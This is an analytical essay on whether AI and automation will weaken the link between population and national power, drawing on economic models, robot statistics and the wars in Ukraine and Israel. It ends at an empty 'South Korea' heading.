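# Will AI decouple national power from population and favour small, capital-rich states?

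## Why population has counted as power, and the claim that AI changes this

National power is a state's ability, relative to others, to get what it wants in international affairs. For most of history a large population has been one of its main sources, because states need people to produce goods, pay taxes and fight. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that connection. If software and robots can do much of the work that people now do, a rich state with few or ageing citizens might be able to compete with a far more populous one.

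Decoupling here means a weakening of the link between a state's population and its power. A capital-rich state has much wealth and equipment per person, whatever its size. Singapore and the United States are both capital-rich. Much of the difficulty with the claim is that large, rich states can buy machines too.

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines power in much the same way and warns against reducing it to a single number. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of international relations as an academic field, listed population as only one of nine elements of national power, alongside others such as geography, industrial capacity and the quality of government. Scholars have since proposed many indices of power, but these tend to perform poorly outside the cases that inspired them; an army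 that excels at tank battles, for example, may do badly against guerrillas.

### What people supply

A population supplies a state with workers, soldiers, taxpayers and a home market. Workers matter because, at equal productivity, twice as many people produce twice as much. Daniels and Chang roughly approximate a group's military power before the Industrial Revolution by the number of people it could arm, which also indicated how many it could tax. Industrial capacity later became part of the estimate, because armed forces came to need ships, tanks and aircraft, and the steel and oil to build and run them. This loosened the link between population and power well before AI.

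Tax revenue matters most for things whose price does not depend on the size of the country. A spy satellite costs about the same for a country of six million people as for one of three hundred million, but the larger country divides the cost among more taxpayers. If machines replace workers, a government could still raise this revenue by taxing the machines' owners instead of wage-earners, provided that the owners do not move their profits abroad.

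A large home market lets firms recover the cost of developing a product from domestic buyers before they export anything. It also gives the government bargaining power, since foreign firms will accept conditions in return for access. Automation does less to replace a large home market than to replace workers. A robot can do a factory worker's job but doesn't buy goods, although its owner may spend the proceeds.

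### Seven states in three different orders

The figures below show how much the choice of measure matters. Output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. The GDP figures are International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates for 2026 at market exchange rates. The populations of the four largest states come from Worldometer's *most populous countries*, and the other three populations are round numbers. Output per head is output divided by population.

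| State | Population (millions) | Output ($ trillion) | Output per head ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 4.06 | 2,700 |
| China | 1,413 | 21.55 | 15,200 |
| United States | 349 | 32.64 | 93,500 |
| Japan | 122 | 4.34 | 35,500 |
| South Korea | about 52 | 2.25 | about 43,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | about 11 | 0.66 | about 60,000 |
| Singapore | about 6 | 0.67 | about 110,000 |

Excluding the United States, ranking the countries by output per head exactly reverses their ranking by population, with Singapore first and India last. Ranking them by total output gives a third order. The United States comes first, producing one and a half times as much as China with a quarter of the people. India has twelve times Japan's population but produces slightly less than Japan. Singapore produces about a sixth as much as India with less than one two-hundredth of the people, but only 2% as much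 as the United States.

Population still affects these numbers. According to The Express Tribune's *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026), the IMF expects India's output to reach $4.52 trillion in 2027, enough to pass Japan. It puts growth in 2026 at 7% for India and 0.7% for Japan, where ageing weighs on the economy. But other factors matter too. The IMF also expects the United Kingdom, with little more than half of Japan's population, to overtake Japan in 2027. The yen fell to a forty-year low against the dollar over the summer, which reduces Japan's output in dollars even if the country produces as much as before.

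The comparison with China also depends on how its output is converted into dollars. Daniels and Chang expected China's economy to be larger than America's for the foreseeable future. It is larger after adjusting for China's lower prices, but smaller at market exchange rates. Market rates are better for estimating what a state can import, including advanced chips, while price-adjusted figures are better for estimating how many soldiers or engineers it can pay at home.

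### A warning from 1938

Even total output can be a misleading measure of power. Daniels and Chang cite an example from Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic assessment. Marshall pointed out that in 1938 Japan had roughly half the population of the United States and a tenth of its output, yet it built a navy that challenged the Americans in wartime. A state with fewer people and a smaller economy can still be dangerous in one kind of warfare if it concentrates its resources there.

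However, the case is a poor precedent for small, capital-rich states. With half the people and a tenth of the output, Japan had a fifth of the output per head, so it was much poorer as well as smaller. Its navy shows what a country can achieve by concentrating its effort, but is not evidence about whether wealth can substitute for people. Japan also lost the war to an opponent that could replace ships and aircraft far faster, and a large economy matters most in a war that long.

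### New elements, changed weights and altered goals

Daniels and Chang compare a major technology to a change of climate because it alters which traits help a state compete, so a state's old strengths and handicaps may no longer matter. They sort the effects into three groups.

New technologies can make new resources important to national power, as railways did with steel and nuclear weapons did with uranium. For AI, Daniels and Chang list data, skilled AI scientists and engineers, organisations able to use the technology, and compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which AI is trained and run. They name Israel and Taiwan, along with the United States and China, among the states that generally lead on these measures, so a state can lead with a small population. They also observe that medium-sized powers may have a chance to adopt innovations faster than large ones in periods of rapid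 change.

Other elements of national power are old but change in importance, and Daniels and Chang's main example of one that may come to matter less is population. They argue that AI will take over routine mental labour, such as working out which equipment needs maintenance or going through intelligence photographs, as machines took over routine physical labour during industrialisation. An armed force then needs fewer people to stay operational, and may need to send fewer of them into combat in a major war. Daniels and Chang imagine defence planners counting autonomous systems and the domestic supply of AI chips as they once counted soldiers and young adults fit to recruit.

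Scientific talent, by contrast, becomes more important if AI makes each good scientist more productive, because a country with many good scientists then gains more than a country with few. Their example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods and so spares biologists a slow procedure that requires skill. They expect this to extend the lead of countries that already host, or can attract, a disproportionate share of the world's best researchers. This slightly strengthens the case for small states, since they can attract researchers. The prediction depends on AI remaining an assistant, because if AI systems came to do most of the research themselves, the advantage would shift to whoever has the machines.

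The last group is the goals states pursue as a means to security and wealth. Before industrialisation, conquest was a main route to riches; afterwards a state could grow by raising productivity. Daniels and Chang worry that AI will tempt states to aim propaganda at foreign populations and economies, and to tighten control at home. A government that fears its people must spend more to watch a larger population. In East Germany, more than 1.5% of the people worked for the secret police or informed for it. Automated surveillance lowers the cost of watching each additional citizen, and the saving is greatest for a populous authoritarian state. AI may therefore make a large population cheaper to rule even as the state needs it less.

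Daniels and Chang present these ideas as early thinking. They say that population may lose importance but do not estimate by how much. They also deny that power has a universal measure, so a single number is unlikely to settle the question. The substitution argument therefore depends on evidence about particular jobs and weapons.

### From volatile power to chips

Allan Dafoe raised an earlier, more open-ended version of the concern in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. He lists "shifts and volatility in national power" among the risks of advanced AI, alongside dangers such as job losses and an arms race that sacrifices safety. He asks which countries are best placed to seize economic dominance through AI, and thinks AI will probably widen inequality between countries. One reason is that AI businesses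 seem to have large returns to scale and to cluster in a few places, so a handful of firms, and their home countries, could take most of the gains. Such concentration would not favour small states as such, and would disadvantage those outside the clusters.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) made the idea much more definite. It says that a state's influence has historically rested on wealth and population size, and that automation changes this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a large group of capable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) rivals a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". In their view, a state's power will then depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

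AI could change how an economy grows by letting capital supply labour as well as machines. Ordinarily, a country that keeps buying machines runs short of people to operate them, and each new machine adds less than the one before. Raising and educating more workers takes about twenty years, unless they immigrate. If a chip can run a program that does a skilled person's job, a government or firm can enlarge the workforce in the time it takes to build a data centre.

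Hendrycks and colleagues state this mechanism in a single paragraph, without a model or data, in a paper that sets out a wider strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. It also covers less than it seems to, because software agents do the work of people at desks, and a state still needs people to load ships and hold trenches. More important for small states, population is only one of the two historical supports of power that the paper names. If population stops mattering, the other support, wealth, still does. In the paper's account, power depends on the total number of chips a country can use, not on chips per citizen. The distribution of compute among countries therefore matters a great deal, and it need not follow income per head.

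### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI will separate power from population may mean that automation will offset ageing, that small rich states will gain on populous ones, or that population will stop mattering. These three claims need different evidence, and the one about small states does not follow from the other two. Binder has discussed the small-state claim for countries with automated industry, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz has discussed it for capital-rich countries and their armed forces.

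Japan's ageing population is shrinking by about 0.55% a year, according to Worldometer, so output per head must grow by about that much to keep total output level. The share of people of working age matters too, so output per worker has to grow faster than that, but automation could plausibly make this possible. Japan would then be better off than it would have been without automation, but not necessarily more powerful, because power is relative. Daniels and Chang name the United States, China, Western Europe and Russia as facing the same demographic trouble to varying degrees. If automation offsets the effects of ageing, it would help China, with its 1.4 billion people, as well as Japan.

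In the extreme case of full automation, machines do all the physical and mental work that production needs, so output is the number of machines multiplied by what each produces. Population no longer enters this formula directly, but it still affects output if larger states have more machines. If two states have the same amount of machinery per person and one has 58 times as many people, roughly the ratio between the United States and Singapore, the larger state owns 58 times as many machines and produces 58 times as much. The ratio was the same when people did the work, so the smaller state has gained nothing relative to the larger one.

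Singapore is somewhat richer per head than the United States. A fairer illustration would therefore assume that its machinery per person exceeds America's by the same proportion as its output per head does now. The United States would still own about 49 times as many machines. Past population affects this result, because generations of workers and savers built up the American stock. Even if people stopped being a cause of power, the ranking of states could stay much the same.

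A small state has a better chance of gaining on a populous country if that country is poor. India has about 246 times as many people as Singapore, but under full automation their labour would add nothing to India's output. If Singapore had 40 times as much machinery per person as India, which is close to its present lead in output per head, India would still have about six times as much machinery in total. If Singapore had 100 times as much per person, India would have about two and a half times as much in total. These ratios are invented and assume that India does not catch up, but they show that a small state could gain on India much more readily than on the United States.

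Small states need more than automation to gain on large rich ones. They might adopt the machines years earlier, or obtain a share of the world's chips far above their share of its output. They might also pursue a goal that takes only a fixed amount of strength, such as deterring invasion. A state can do that without matching a great power's output, and machines may make it possible for states whose populations were too small to supply enough soldiers.

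## Can machines replace a working population?

Firms bought machines to make up for scarce workers long before AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) found in *Demographics and Automation* that countries adopt more industrial robots as their populations age. They attribute this to a shortage of middle-aged workers, who specialise in manual production. MIT News reports that ageing alone accounts for 35% of the variation in robot adoption among countries, and that industry in American cities that age faster also invests more in robots.

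Robots may not make up for the loss of workers as a population ages. In the working-paper version of their study, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) concluded that ageing could raise or lower overall productivity once firms respond by automating. They expected productivity gains in the industries that are easiest to automate, and found them. But an ageing country needs more nurses, and nursing is harder to automate than car-making.

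The table compares three ageing countries. Installation figures are for 2025 in China and Japan and for 2024 in South Korea. The other columns are for 2024.

| State | Robots installed in the year | Robots in use | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | about 2 million | 166 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 450,500 | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,600 | about 390,000 | 1,220 |

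The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. China's installations are from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and Japan's are from a Chinese-language report by 李 (2026), *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*. The Korean installations and the Japanese stock are from The Robot Report, a trade publication. The other two stocks are calculated from the national shares in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and the last column is from a later IFR release.

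South Korea, whose army is also short of recruits, has seven times as many robots per manufacturing worker as China. But China has more than twice as many robots as Japan and South Korea combined, and its per-worker figure is uncertain. In 2025 the IFR put it at 567 per 10,000 workers, ahead of Japan. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) attributes the change since then to updated official Chinese employment statistics.

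China is therefore also turning to robots, on a much larger scale than its smaller neighbours. Its robot installations rose by 20% in 2025, to 59% of the world total, while Japan's fell by 19%. Robots may help Japan cope with ageing, but they aren't helping it gain on China. Xinhua reports that the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages.

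### What partial automation might add

*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to estimate the effect on whole economies. It simulates 17 regions up to 2050, with workers of three skill levels and firms that adopt a new technology only when it is profitable. That happens soonest where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap, so rich regions automate first and attract capital from the others.

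With automation, projected output in 2050 is 12.9% higher in Western Europe, 12.7% higher in Japan and 5.1% higher in the United States than it would be without it. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa are worse off. Mexico produces 3.6% less because the capital that can operate there at a profit shrinks by 9.2%. Forcing firms to automate doesn't help regions that had held back from automating, except India, where it raises output by at most 1.5%.

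These results partly support decoupling, since rich regions gain on populous poor ones. Japan also gains about 7% relative to the United States, a modest improvement over three decades. If Japan's population keeps declining at its present rate, it will be about 12% smaller by 2050. The simulation is now mainly of historical interest, because it extrapolates from changes in American wages and profits since 1980. In it, China also delays automation until 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the robot figures.

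The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) collects newer estimates of how much AI will raise output, which range from about 1% to more than 45%. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years for the United States, Goldman Sachs's is 7% worldwide, and the highest ten-year estimate is 20 to 45%. The council advises the American president, and the paper promotes his AI policies, but most of its data come from outside the government.

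Japan's population will fall by about 5% in ten years at the present rate. If Japan gained as much from AI as these studies expect elsewhere, the gain Acemoglu estimates would not offset the decline, Goldman Sachs's would slightly exceed it, and the highest would make ageing a minor problem. Economists therefore disagree about whether AI can make up for a shrinking workforce. The lowest estimates look too low, because AI has become far more capable since 2024. The council argues that AI investment, which added 1.3% to American output at an annual rate in early 2025, seems to rule them out, but that figure measures spending on data centres and equipment, not the productivity gains Acemoglu was estimating.

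Benzell and colleagues assume in their baseline that technology advances at the same pace everywhere, and they find that the United States gains less than Japan. The council asks whether the leaders in AI might instead pull ahead of other countries, as industrialising countries did in the nineteenth century. It doesn't predict this, but on current data it ranks the United States first on most measures of AI, China second and the European Union third. Small states do well in its per-person comparisons, and Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other countries. But total private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, which ranked second. Some Gulf governments are also investing heavily.

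### An economy that builds its own workers

Nearly all these estimates assume that people will still do part of the work. The exception in the council's list is a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do everything and output grows by 45% a year. The council excludes that case from its analysis.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do physical work as well as cognitive work. He uses AGI to mean AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. People have used remote-controlled arms for decades to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, so machines can already do skilled work under competent control. AGI would make that control cheap.

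To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables cover 402 American industries in 2017. He assumes that robots replace the workers and production methods otherwise stay the same.

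Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Per dollar of output, A is the materials and services that production uses up, D is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and B is the stock of buildings and machines that production needs. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The three terms on the right are inputs, replacements and new capacity. One mix of industries gives the highest g. In an imaginary economy with a single product, each dollar of yearly output might use up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements, and need 80 cents of capital. The remaining 45 cents can buy enough capital to produce another 56 cents of yearly output, so the economy grows at 56% a year and doubles in about 1.2 years.

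The real tables produce a similar result. In Binder's longer technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), output doubles in 1.2 years if factories keep their present hours and in about 0.9 years if they run round the clock. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, doubling at present hours takes 2.1 years. With more expensive mining and fuel, construction delays and an allowance for consumption, doubling takes 2.2 years even if factories run round the clock.

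Growth would be slower in the first years because the country would have to expand the industries that make machines. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now, but would make up 17% in the mix of output that grows fastest. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and then again in another two.

A country's size has little to do with these speeds. On comparable data, output doubles in 1.3 years in the United States, 1.4 in Japan, 1.1 in Belgium and 1.8 in Germany. But the method assumes that a country doesn't trade, which is a tolerable simplification for the United States and not for Belgium, which would have to import many of the machines its growth requires.

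### The cost of 45 million machine workers

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, and a robot that never stopped would work 8,760, so replacing 45 million workers would take about 10 million robots. At $30,000 each, which assumes production on the scale of the car industry, they would cost $0.3 trillion. Computing would add perhaps $0.15 trillion if, as in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could plausibly range over four orders of magnitude.

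The machines that replace workers would also need factories and equipment. At an assumed $150,000 per worker replaced, these would cost $6.75 trillion, about fifteen times as much as the robots and computing. The cost would be lower, perhaps as low as $1.5 trillion, if the factories also ran round the clock.

Cheap robots could help a country offset ageing, but a small economy would also need many new workplaces to become a large one. Japan already has workplaces for the people who are retiring, and could put robots in many of them. Singapore would have to build workplaces for 45 million additional workers. The robots would cost it less than half a year's output, but the factories and equipment would cost ten years' output, or more than two years' output on the lower figure.

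### Do small states gain?

Binder claims that a state with few people and an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous state without one. This is true if his growth rates are even roughly right. But if both states automate and double their output every year, the ratio between their outputs stays the same.

A head start would change this because, as Binder points out, a two-year lead means four times the production once output doubles every year. America's economy is 49 times as large as Singapore's, so Singapore would need between five and six doublings to match America's present output. If the first doubling took four years, the second took two and each later one took a year, Singapore would catch up in nearly ten years, provided the American economy did not grow in the meantime. Catching India on the same assumptions would take between six and seven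 years.

Rapid growth could also favour large economies outright. Tom Davidson sets out the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative. Once output can buy more labour, including the labour of researchers, growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. The paper illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 - k\*Y0\*t)

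Here Y0 is the starting output, t is the time in years and k determines how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is k times current output. With k = 0.01, an economy that starts at 8 initially grows by 8% a year, and one that starts at 1 grows by 1%. After ten years the larger has reached 8/(1 - 0.8) = 40 and the smaller 1/(1 - 0.1) = 1.1, so the larger economy has gone from 8 times the size of the smaller to 36 times.

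In this model, a head start does little for a small state, which would have to grow alone for 87.5 years to raise its output from 1 to 8. If its output doubled every year instead, it would need three years. The equation can't hold for long, since it makes the larger economy's output infinite after 12.5 years, but it shows how much the benefit of a head start depends on whether growth rates rise with size.

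Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. The United States and its allies produce more than half, and could outgrow everyone else. A small state inside the larger bloc would share in its growth, so its choice of partners could matter more than its size. But it would have little say over the terms, and no country can make everything it needs. Forethought imagines output falling to a third for a time if the leading country suddenly stopped trading.

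Diffusion, the spread of technology from the leading states to others, is a more serious problem for the argument. Copying an invention is easier than making one, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers abroad, for example in German factories, so many of the new machines would end up in Germany. It thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying.

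Britain is an encouraging precedent for smaller countries. Its share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, when it had far fewer people than China or India. Forethought uses the example to suggest how the United States could pass half of world output, but Britain was also a smaller country that overtook populous ones by industrialising first. It lost its lead as other countries industrialised. The spread of AI would likewise help a small state keep up with the leaders, but make it harder to stay ahead of a populous rival.

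### Tasks that machines cannot do

All of this assumes that machines can take over every task that production needs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks left to people, which they call weak links, will hold back the whole economy for a long time. In their model a machine can replace a person within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another, so total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is infinite.

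Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American data and project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The underlying measurements are rough, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines took over in each year, a step they describe as heroic. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

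Binder replies that freed workers can move to the tasks that remain. If people must still do one task in twenty, and all of them move to it, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. He adds that an industrial economy can grow without automating doctors, lawyers or babysitters, because factories don't depend on them. This is a good answer for military production but a weaker one for living standards. It also assumes that office workers can retrain fairly quickly, for example as maintenance technicians.

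Office work already seems to be automating faster than the historical pattern would suggest. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Physical work is much further from full automation. The world's factories had 177 robots for every 10,000 workers in 2024, according to the IFR. If mining, construction or repair still needs many people, workers become the scarce input, and a populous country has more of them. Population would then still matter in a highly automated economy, though less than it does now.

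### States that no longer need their citizens

If machines did remove the last of these bottlenecks, governments would need their citizens less. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the resulting danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse of some oil-rich countries, and Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate." A government that lives on taxes from wages has reason to keep its people healthy, educated and willing to work, whereas one that lives on oil, which political scientists call a rentier state, can neglect them. Income from machines could have the same effect as oil.

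*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) formally models a related danger. In the model, automation raises capital owners' share of income, which makes workers more likely to revolt. A state that represents the owners can share income with the workers or repress them. Sharing costs more as automation advances, because it takes more to keep people content, while repression costs a fixed share of output. The state therefore turns to repression as capital accumulates, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak. In an extension that begins with a democracy, the owners eventually support a coup.

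The model assumes a government that serves the owners of capital, but governments have treated workers in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Mexico, where the state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, with the United States, where the authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers.

Resource-rich states differ too. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a fund for future generations. Botswana has held regular elections and spent heavily on schools while relying largely on diamonds for income. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates give their citizens generous benefits but limited political power. A government with resource income doesn't have to neglect its people, and institutions that predate the income seem to make a difference. A small population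 also helps, because the same income provides more for each citizen.

These examples are less reassuring about full automation than they seem, because even an oil state needs people to staff its ministries, police and army, and those people can refuse to cooperate. A government with machines for those jobs would depend on its citizens for very little. It could become more powerful abroad while its people lost their influence over it, and measures of output or firepower would not show this loss. Citizens stay protected longest where some essential work still needs people, because a state that neglects their health and schooling then weakens itself.

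## Can machines replace soldiers?

Rich countries have been replacing soldiers with equipment for about a century. *The rise and fall of armies* (Adams, 2024) traces the share of the population under arms in ten European countries over a thousand years. The share rose for about nine hundred years and has fallen since the early twentieth century. Adams attributes the rise to more productive farming. A poor country needs nearly everyone to grow food, but as its farms become more productive, it can spare more people to fight. The share later fell because equipment became cheaper relative to soldiers.

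In his model, N soldiers and G units of equipment together produce military power X:

X = (αN^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α)G^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

Here α is the weight of soldiers, and ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily equipment can replace them. If ε is 1 or less, an army without soldiers has no power, however much equipment it has, but if ε is above 1, equipment could in principle fight alone.

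A worker who joins the army stops producing Z units of goods, so each soldier costs the country Z units of equipment. A government that wants the most power for its resources then chooses

G/N = (Z(1−α)/α)^ε

Adams uses data from 1816 to 2007 to estimate that ε is between 1.15 and 1.24. At those values, a doubling of productivity multiplies equipment per soldier by about 2.2 to 2.4, and the share of the population in the army eventually falls towards zero. But the estimate is only a little above the threshold at which soldiers become dispensable, and it comes from a period when people operated nearly all the equipment. AI that operates weapons itself could raise ε, but we can't tell from past data whether it will.

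Population still matters in the model when equipment does nearly all the fighting. Power then depends on how much a country spends on equipment, and that spending comes out of total output, which is productivity multiplied by population. A smaller economy can compensate by spending a larger share of its output. If a war puts everything at stake, Adams's equations imply that both sides spend the same amount, a quarter of their combined output. A state whose rival produces twice as much would spend 75% of its output on arms, and the rival 37.5%. If the rival produced three times as much, the state would have to spend everything it produces.

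### Who has most to gain

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues that replacing people with machines appeals most to wealthy countries with small populations or expensive labour. He names Australia, Canada and many European states, whose armed forces often struggle to recruit, and calls Israel a classic example of a country with more capital than labour. He also cites Mick Ryan, an Australian general who thought that AI and robotics together could overcome the handicap of a small population.

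It is less certain whether these countries gain from automating. In Horowitz's theory, the gain depends on what the technology costs, how far an armed force must reorganise to use it, and how fast others copy it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. Small states might likewise reorganise faster than large ones, but being small does not guarantee it.

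As in industry, the spread of military AI would help small states keep up but not stay ahead. Horowitz expects it to spread quickly if it comes mostly from commercial technology, where companies in countries such as Singapore could lead or follow closely. If the most valuable applications are purely military, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, they will spread slowly and favour the leading military powers. In that case, Horowitz expects competition to stay mainly among the United States, China and Russia.

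He also saw that AI might undo an advantage that rich states now have. Since the Second World War, modern armed forces have preferred small numbers of excellent weapons, which suits a country with money and few recruits. Swarms of cheap, networked robots could make expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable. And if every advanced force has machines of similar quality, each has reason to seek an advantage in numbers. This would increase the importance of mass, meaning the number of soldiers, weapons or machines that a force can field and replace.

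### Closing a gap of five to one

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War how much numbers matter when every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Suppose one side has *A* units that each destroy *a* enemy units per day, and the other has *B* units that each destroy *b*. The first side then loses *bB* units a day and the second loses *aA*. Throughout the battle, *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant, so the side with the larger value of effectiveness times the square of its numbers wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

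By this rule, an army of 100,000 facing 500,000 equally good soldiers would have to become 25 times as effective to match them. Suppose its government could buy a machine as useful as a soldier for $20,000. The government would need 400,000 machines, which would cost $8 billion, or about 1.2% of Singapore's yearly output. The table shows what happens when the rival buys machines too.

| Spending on machines | Smaller force | Larger force | Effectiveness the smaller force needs |
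|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side buys any | 100,000 | 500,000 | 25 times |
| Smaller side spends $8 billion | 500,000 | 500,000 | equal |
| Both spend $8 billion | 500,000 | 900,000 | 3.2 times |
| Larger side spends $40 billion, smaller $8 billion | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 25 times |

Automation removes most of a populous rival's advantage over a small state if the rival's economy is no larger, and the original armies matter less as both sides buy more machines. But a rival with five times the output can restore the original gap by spending the same share of its output on machines as the small state does. Under full automation, the ratio of machines would follow the ratio of industrial output.

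The $8 billion also excludes replacements. If each machine lasts a month in combat, keeping 400,000 in the field costs $96 billion a year, about a seventh of Singapore's output. However, the square law can exaggerate the value of numbers. Where terrain lets only a few units fight at a time, strength rises in proportion to numbers, and the smaller force needs to be only five times as effective. The larger assumption is that a $20,000 machine can do everything a soldier does, and the war in Ukraine offers the most evidence on whether it can.

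### Ukraine

Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia and has fought it for nearly five years, with foreign money and weapons. It is not a capital-rich state, so its experience is better evidence about cheap machines than about wealth. Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's main programme for buying small drones, expects Ukraine to build 6 to 7 million small attack drones in 2026, according to vlasti.net's Ukrainian-language summary of his Reuters interview. Pilots steer most of these through an onboard camera, using them as guided munitions. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament who works on defence, said in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

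Machines have also taken over much of the dangerous work of carrying supplies. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, cites Defence Ministry figures showing that ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. Most are supply runs, because Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* reports that Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 ground robots in the first seven months of the year.

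Ground robots replace drivers and stretcher-bearers more readily than infantry. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an attack in which Russian drones defeated the entire robot force. Axe expects later attempts to have a better chance, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Autonomy is improving too. A Ukrainian unit's robot drove almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, according to *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026). But soldiers had mapped the route beforehand, and the crew still watched for mines and Russian drones.

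Ukraine remains short of soldiers. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. In November, Farrell photographed National Guard troops near Kyiv keeping protesters out of a house that held detained conscripts. Drones may even hinder recruiting, because they make service at the front so dangerous.

Russia is automating as well. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, although Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 is only 3,213. By either count, Ukraine has no monopoly on ground robots. Both armies also build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*.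 Ukraine's machines have helped it hold off a larger army, but how many it can build depends partly on factories in China, which also supplies Russia.

### Israel

Israel comes much closer to the small, capital-rich state that the argument describes. Before October 2023 it relied on what Israelis called a "small and smart army", a compact, technologically advanced standing force that could call up reserves in an emergency. Yehoshua (2026) writes in *IDF pushes manpower revolution to avert crisis amid shortage of 12,000 soldiers* that the model worked reasonably well in short wars and planned operations. Hamas's surprise attack on 7 October 2023 discredited it, and the war that followed has required large forces on several fronts for years.

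Four battalions guarded the Gaza border before the attack. By August 2026, sixteen were deployed along the border and inside Gaza. The northern sector went from four battalions to fifteen, and the Syrian border from one brigade to three. The army was still short of about 12,000 soldiers, including some 7,500 combat troops. In November, The Jerusalem Post's *IDF recalls discharged soldiers amid manpower crisis* put the shortage at about 15,000 and reported that the army was calling up combat soldiers who had finished compulsory service only months earlier.

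Israel's reserves have grown by about 35% since 2023, according to i24NEWS's *Head of the IDF Manpower Directorate’s staff warns* (2026), but the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, still says that the army must expand. In June the army warned that it needed 8,000 reservists a day (Yehoshua, 2026, *IDF warns 8,000 reservists a day needed as conscription law stalls*). It is also losing engineers and programmers to civilian employers, so a high-technology army has to compete for scarce technical staff too.

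The shortage is partly political, because many ultra-Orthodox men do not serve. The army expects only about 4,800 of them to enlist this year, although that is a sharp increase. Israel could therefore find more soldiers without a larger population. Its experience is still evidence against the idea that technology can make a small standing army sufficient. Even with sensors and aircraft, Israel still needed battalions once it chose to occupy ground and guard several borders at once.

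### South Korea

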